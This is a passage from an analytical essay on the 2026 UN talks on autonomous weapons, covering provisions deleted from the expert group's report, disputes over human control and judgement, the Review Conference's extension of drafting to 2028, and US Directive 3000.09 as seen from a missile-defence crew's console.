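| Mission parameters | The system should not significantly change them without a human | Removed |
| Modified weapons | States should review changes that significantly affect targeting | Removed |
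| Permitted targets | States should restrict use to "military objects" | Removed before the final session |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" from making or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully | Removed |
| Ethics | States should ensure due regard for ethical considerations | Removed |

*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), from the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21, compares the report with a June 2026 draft and identifies most of these deletions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the ethical considerations and references to design and development were also removed. It attributes the weakening to "certain states, including Russia and the United States".

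The report no longer recommends a limit on engagements, though armed forces can still set one. This is a loss for crews because, in the example of the base's drone defence, the limit of four shots was the only one that made a person reconsider before the system fired again.

The lack of a review for modified weapons also matters, because an update can introduce mistakes that the crew isn't looking for. The subject may come up again. In a United Nations transcript from the week after the report's adoption, France lists it among the questions that need more expert discussion, and the United States says the group ran out of time on it.

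The dispute over the clause on unforeseeable effects was about how much a commander must know beforehand. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the available information, but doesn't require commanders to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. The United States thought the clause repeated another one. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the draft without objection and fully reflected existing law. If Austria was right, removing the clause doesn't change commanders' duties to civilians, but it removes a plain statement of those duties that would have helped a commander who signs an authorisation for 13 square kilometres and two hours.

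Delegates also removed a requirement, which they had added after December, that a weapon's operation be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to 한겨레21, Russia, India and Israel objected that some of these terms were unclear. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it.

A delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions. Traceability, for example, meant recording and preserving a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that somebody can reconstruct them. An inquiry needs these records to find out what an operator saw before a mistaken shot. The objection that terms were unclear was therefore weakest for traceability, and it would have been easy to keep only that requirement.

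### "Control and human judgement"

Delegates argued over the change in word order. At the September 2025 session, Pakistan had explained human judgement as deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the likely civilian harm is excessive and whether more could be done to reduce it. It had explained human control as the ability to act on those decisions by starting, stopping or changing an attack.

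On these definitions, an overseer with three seconds and a stop button has control but hardly any chance to exercise judgement. A sailor who notices that a track is climbing can exercise judgement, but lacks control if not allowed to interrupt the engagement. Meaningful human control requires both, preferably in people who can communicate in time to act.

The United States objected in 2025 that "human control" was a new term that the law of armed conflict doesn't require, and that states understood it differently. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that the United States also opposed combining judgement and control in a single standard, and wanted the group to spell out existing legal duties and specific measures to meet them. The phrase is vague, so the criticism is fair, but it is less convincing because the specific measures were dropped.

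Before the final session ended, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to attach the word "human" to both judgement and control. Portugal and Pakistan wanted the same, because "control" alone might include control by a machine. Machine control can be useful in missile defence, where an automatic cut-out keeps a gun from firing at a friendly ship. But under the adopted text, a navy could describe its automatic safeguards as the control and the captain's decision to switch the gun on as the human judgement, leaving the operator with neither. Italy describes the human role in the text as exercised "directly or indirectly", which fits this arrangement.

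### What "must" and "should" commit states to

The December draft uses "must" mostly for duties that states already have, such as holding people accountable under the law of armed conflict. It uses "should" for almost everything that would help an operator, including limits on the weapon, a way to deactivate it, training and understandable screens.

The Chair deleted the paragraph on manufacture and transfer after finding no acceptable verb for it, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). As the Chair explained on 3 September, some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked making existing obligations look optional.

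Türkiye went further, stating hours before the report's adoption that "must" reflects only existing obligations and binds each state only to the extent of its own commitments. Neither Türkiye nor the United States has joined Additional Protocol I. The report's use of "must" therefore adds no duty for Türkiye, and "should" marks a recommendation to all states.

Türkiye also put on record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and should not be read "as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. This is one state's interpretation, but it is probably correct about what the group could agree on. Hardly anyone who accepts the Phalanx could demand constant direct control. Türkiye did not explain in its statement what has to replace that control during the seconds when nobody can exercise it, which is the more important question.

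### What the measures would change at the console

The Chair's summary of the adopted report mentions measures for exercising control, reducing risk and ensuring accountability. Neither Human Rights Watch nor France lists deactivation, training or automation bias among the provisions that were lost. But France regrets that the practical side of accountability is missing, and the December draft put the clause on screens under accountability, so that part may now be less detailed.

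The table applies the test to the wording of the December draft:

| Measure | Verb | What a missile-defence crew would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Limit target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Should | Clearer authority, because the crew know when the captain's permission ends |
| Ensure timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction or self-deactivation | Should | Possibly nothing, because a missile that destroys itself would satisfy the clause without a stop button |
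| Train operators in the weapon's capabilities and limitations | Should | Training, if it includes the machine's typical mistakes |
| Provide understandable interfaces | Should | Information, if "understandable" means within a few seconds |
| Prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible" | Should | Possibly training or information, depending on the measures a navy chooses |
| Have a human assess legal obligations within a responsible chain of command | Should | Nothing new for the operator, because the captain can do this beforehand |
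| Investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law of armed conflict | Must | Information, but only after an incident, and only about some incidents |

Training is the most valuable recommendation here. Teaching the Patriot crew about the software's weaknesses might have given them a reason to wait before firing at the Tornado. But a navy could meet the recommendation with a one-hour slide presentation.

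The duty to investigate probably wouldn't cover the losses of the Tornado and the two F/A-18s, because mistakenly shooting down one's own aircraft doesn't usually break the law of armed conflict. It probably wouldn't cover a shot that an operator stopped, either. On 3 September the Chair cut the corresponding paragraph back further, to avoid interfering in states' internal matters.

Nothing in the table gives the crew more time. States could change how crews operate these weapons by requiring software to wait a minimum period before firing when the missile's speed allows it, requiring consent mode against anything that might be a crewed aircraft, or capping the number of tracks that one operator handles. The December draft contains none of these measures. Its closest provision is "timely" deactivation.

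### Who has to check each target

Existing law bears on the overseer's job. Additional Protocol I requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its target is military. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information about the target, judging how reliable that information is, classifying the target under the law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was classified.

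A captain can settle the legal classification of enemy missiles before a voyage, because they are plainly military targets, but nobody can confirm in advance that a particular tracked object will be a missile. Sari argues that when a weapon selects its own targets, the system itself must make that check after somebody has switched it on.

The ICRC, by contrast, holds that people must make every legal judgement before they activate the weapon, and must be satisfied at that point that every strike it might carry out will be lawful. Sari objects that, taken literally, this requirement would make all autonomous weapons illegal, which the ICRC does not claim.

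Sari seems right that a captain can't verify an object that hasn't appeared yet, but the ICRC's position would better protect the people in an airliner. Under it, a captain would have to be satisfied beforehand about every possible shot, and so could hardly set a gun to fire at aircraft beneath a busy air route. In Sari's view, the captain might rely on the machine if people can predict how it will perform and account afterwards for how it did. Sari took that condition from the draft's clause on predictability and traceability, which delegates deleted less than two weeks after the article appeared.

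Sari also describes two alternatives to relying on the machine. The machine can return the decision to a person, which Sari considers self-defeating because it slows the weapon down, or it can hold fire whenever a case is beyond its abilities. Both are dangerous against a supersonic missile, but the overseer needs the machine to return the decision to a person when the track is slow.

### Two more years of drafting

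The report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, where states had to decide what to do with it. Support for a treaty had grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 states declared in September 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its membership. During the conference, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, put support for binding rules at 98 states.

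The conference decides by consensus, so a majority isn't enough to open negotiations on a new protocol. On 20 November it extended the expert group's drafting work to 2028 without agreeing to negotiate one. It left the group to recommend whether the finished document should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a report from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition.

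Russia's delegation said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose the form of control. A missile-defence crew would then keep whatever form of control its navy already provides.

The United States asked for more time to work out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons. It proposed a mandate of several years with more sessions, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The exchanges could help operators if navies shared their systems' mistakes, but navies would be reluctant to reveal to an enemy which tracks their software misidentifies.

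Austria, which wants a treaty, warned that another round of discussion would not settle the questions the last one had left open. France would have accepted a mandate to negotiate but was willing to compromise. Switzerland was open to combining binding rules with political commitments. India preferred to continue structured discussions and warned against stigmatising new technology.

The outcome is somewhat better than Austria feared, because the group now has to produce a document. But the states that opposed a treaty in 2026 can oppose one again in 2028. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but South Africa and India warned against splitting the work between forums. A treaty without the United States would also not bind the military responsible for most of the Patriot and Aegis failures.

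The ICRC had called on states to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027, and ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) repeated the organization's warning during the conference. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes keeping the July draft and adding two provisions. One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A bus that soldiers have borrowed would be off limits, because it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

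These are sensible limits for weapons that roam in search of targets, but they would change little for a ship's crew. Missiles are military by nature, and so are fighter aircraft, even with people aboard. A gun set to fire at fighters would therefore probably remain lawful, and the captain would still depend on software to tell a fighter from an airliner. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules are stricter here because they require a human to approve any attack on a crewed target.

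### American policy

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 describes what operators need in more detail than the December draft does. The department first issued it in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. The new version, which CNAS (2023) reprints with comments, applies to every stage from design to use. In 2026, Wood and Hamilton still described its senior reviews as current policy.

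The directive requires that a weapon's commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not define "appropriate", and American officials have explained that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. A captain's decision to put a gun on automatic can therefore satisfy this requirement.

The rules on operator interfaces and training are more concrete. Screens must show the system's status and be readily understandable to trained operators, who need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Training and doctrine must explain what the weapon can and can't do in realistic conditions. These requirements meet the test on information and training. A clear display of the system's status might have helped the Patriot director who ordered launchers to "ready" while the batteries were in automatic mode.

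Most autonomous weapons also need the two senior reviews described earlier, although the deputy secretary can waive them if the military need is urgent. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons from these reviews, including those that defend a crewed ship or base against saturation attacks (meant to overwhelm a defence by numbers) or time-critical attacks. The exemption covers firing at objects but not at people.

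There are good reasons for this exemption. Such systems have been in service for decades, they operate close to what they defend, and delay can kill the people aboard. They must still meet the directive's requirements on testing, screens and training. But the exemption from senior review also depends on human supervision, and these are the weapons that leave their supervisors the least time to act. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one that operators can stop before it does unacceptable damage, but it does not set a minimum time for stopping it or a share of bad shots that crews must be able to catch.

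It would be better to limit the exemption to weapons that are safe enough without a veto, or weapons whose crews have shown in tests that they stop mistaken shots. For any other weapon, senior officials should see the test results before they allow automatic fire.

The directive is also departmental policy, so a defence secretary can change it without asking Congress. A Senate committee's June 2026 version of the annual defence bill included text on supervising autonomous weapons, intervening in their engagements and keeping records of incidents. That text has no legal force unless it is included in the enacted bill.

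Under such a law, a duty to supervise would add little for a missile-defence crew that already has someone at the console. A duty to allow intervention would help if it specified how much time the operator has and permitted the operator to use it. Incident records could help most, provided that "incident" includes shots that operators stopped.
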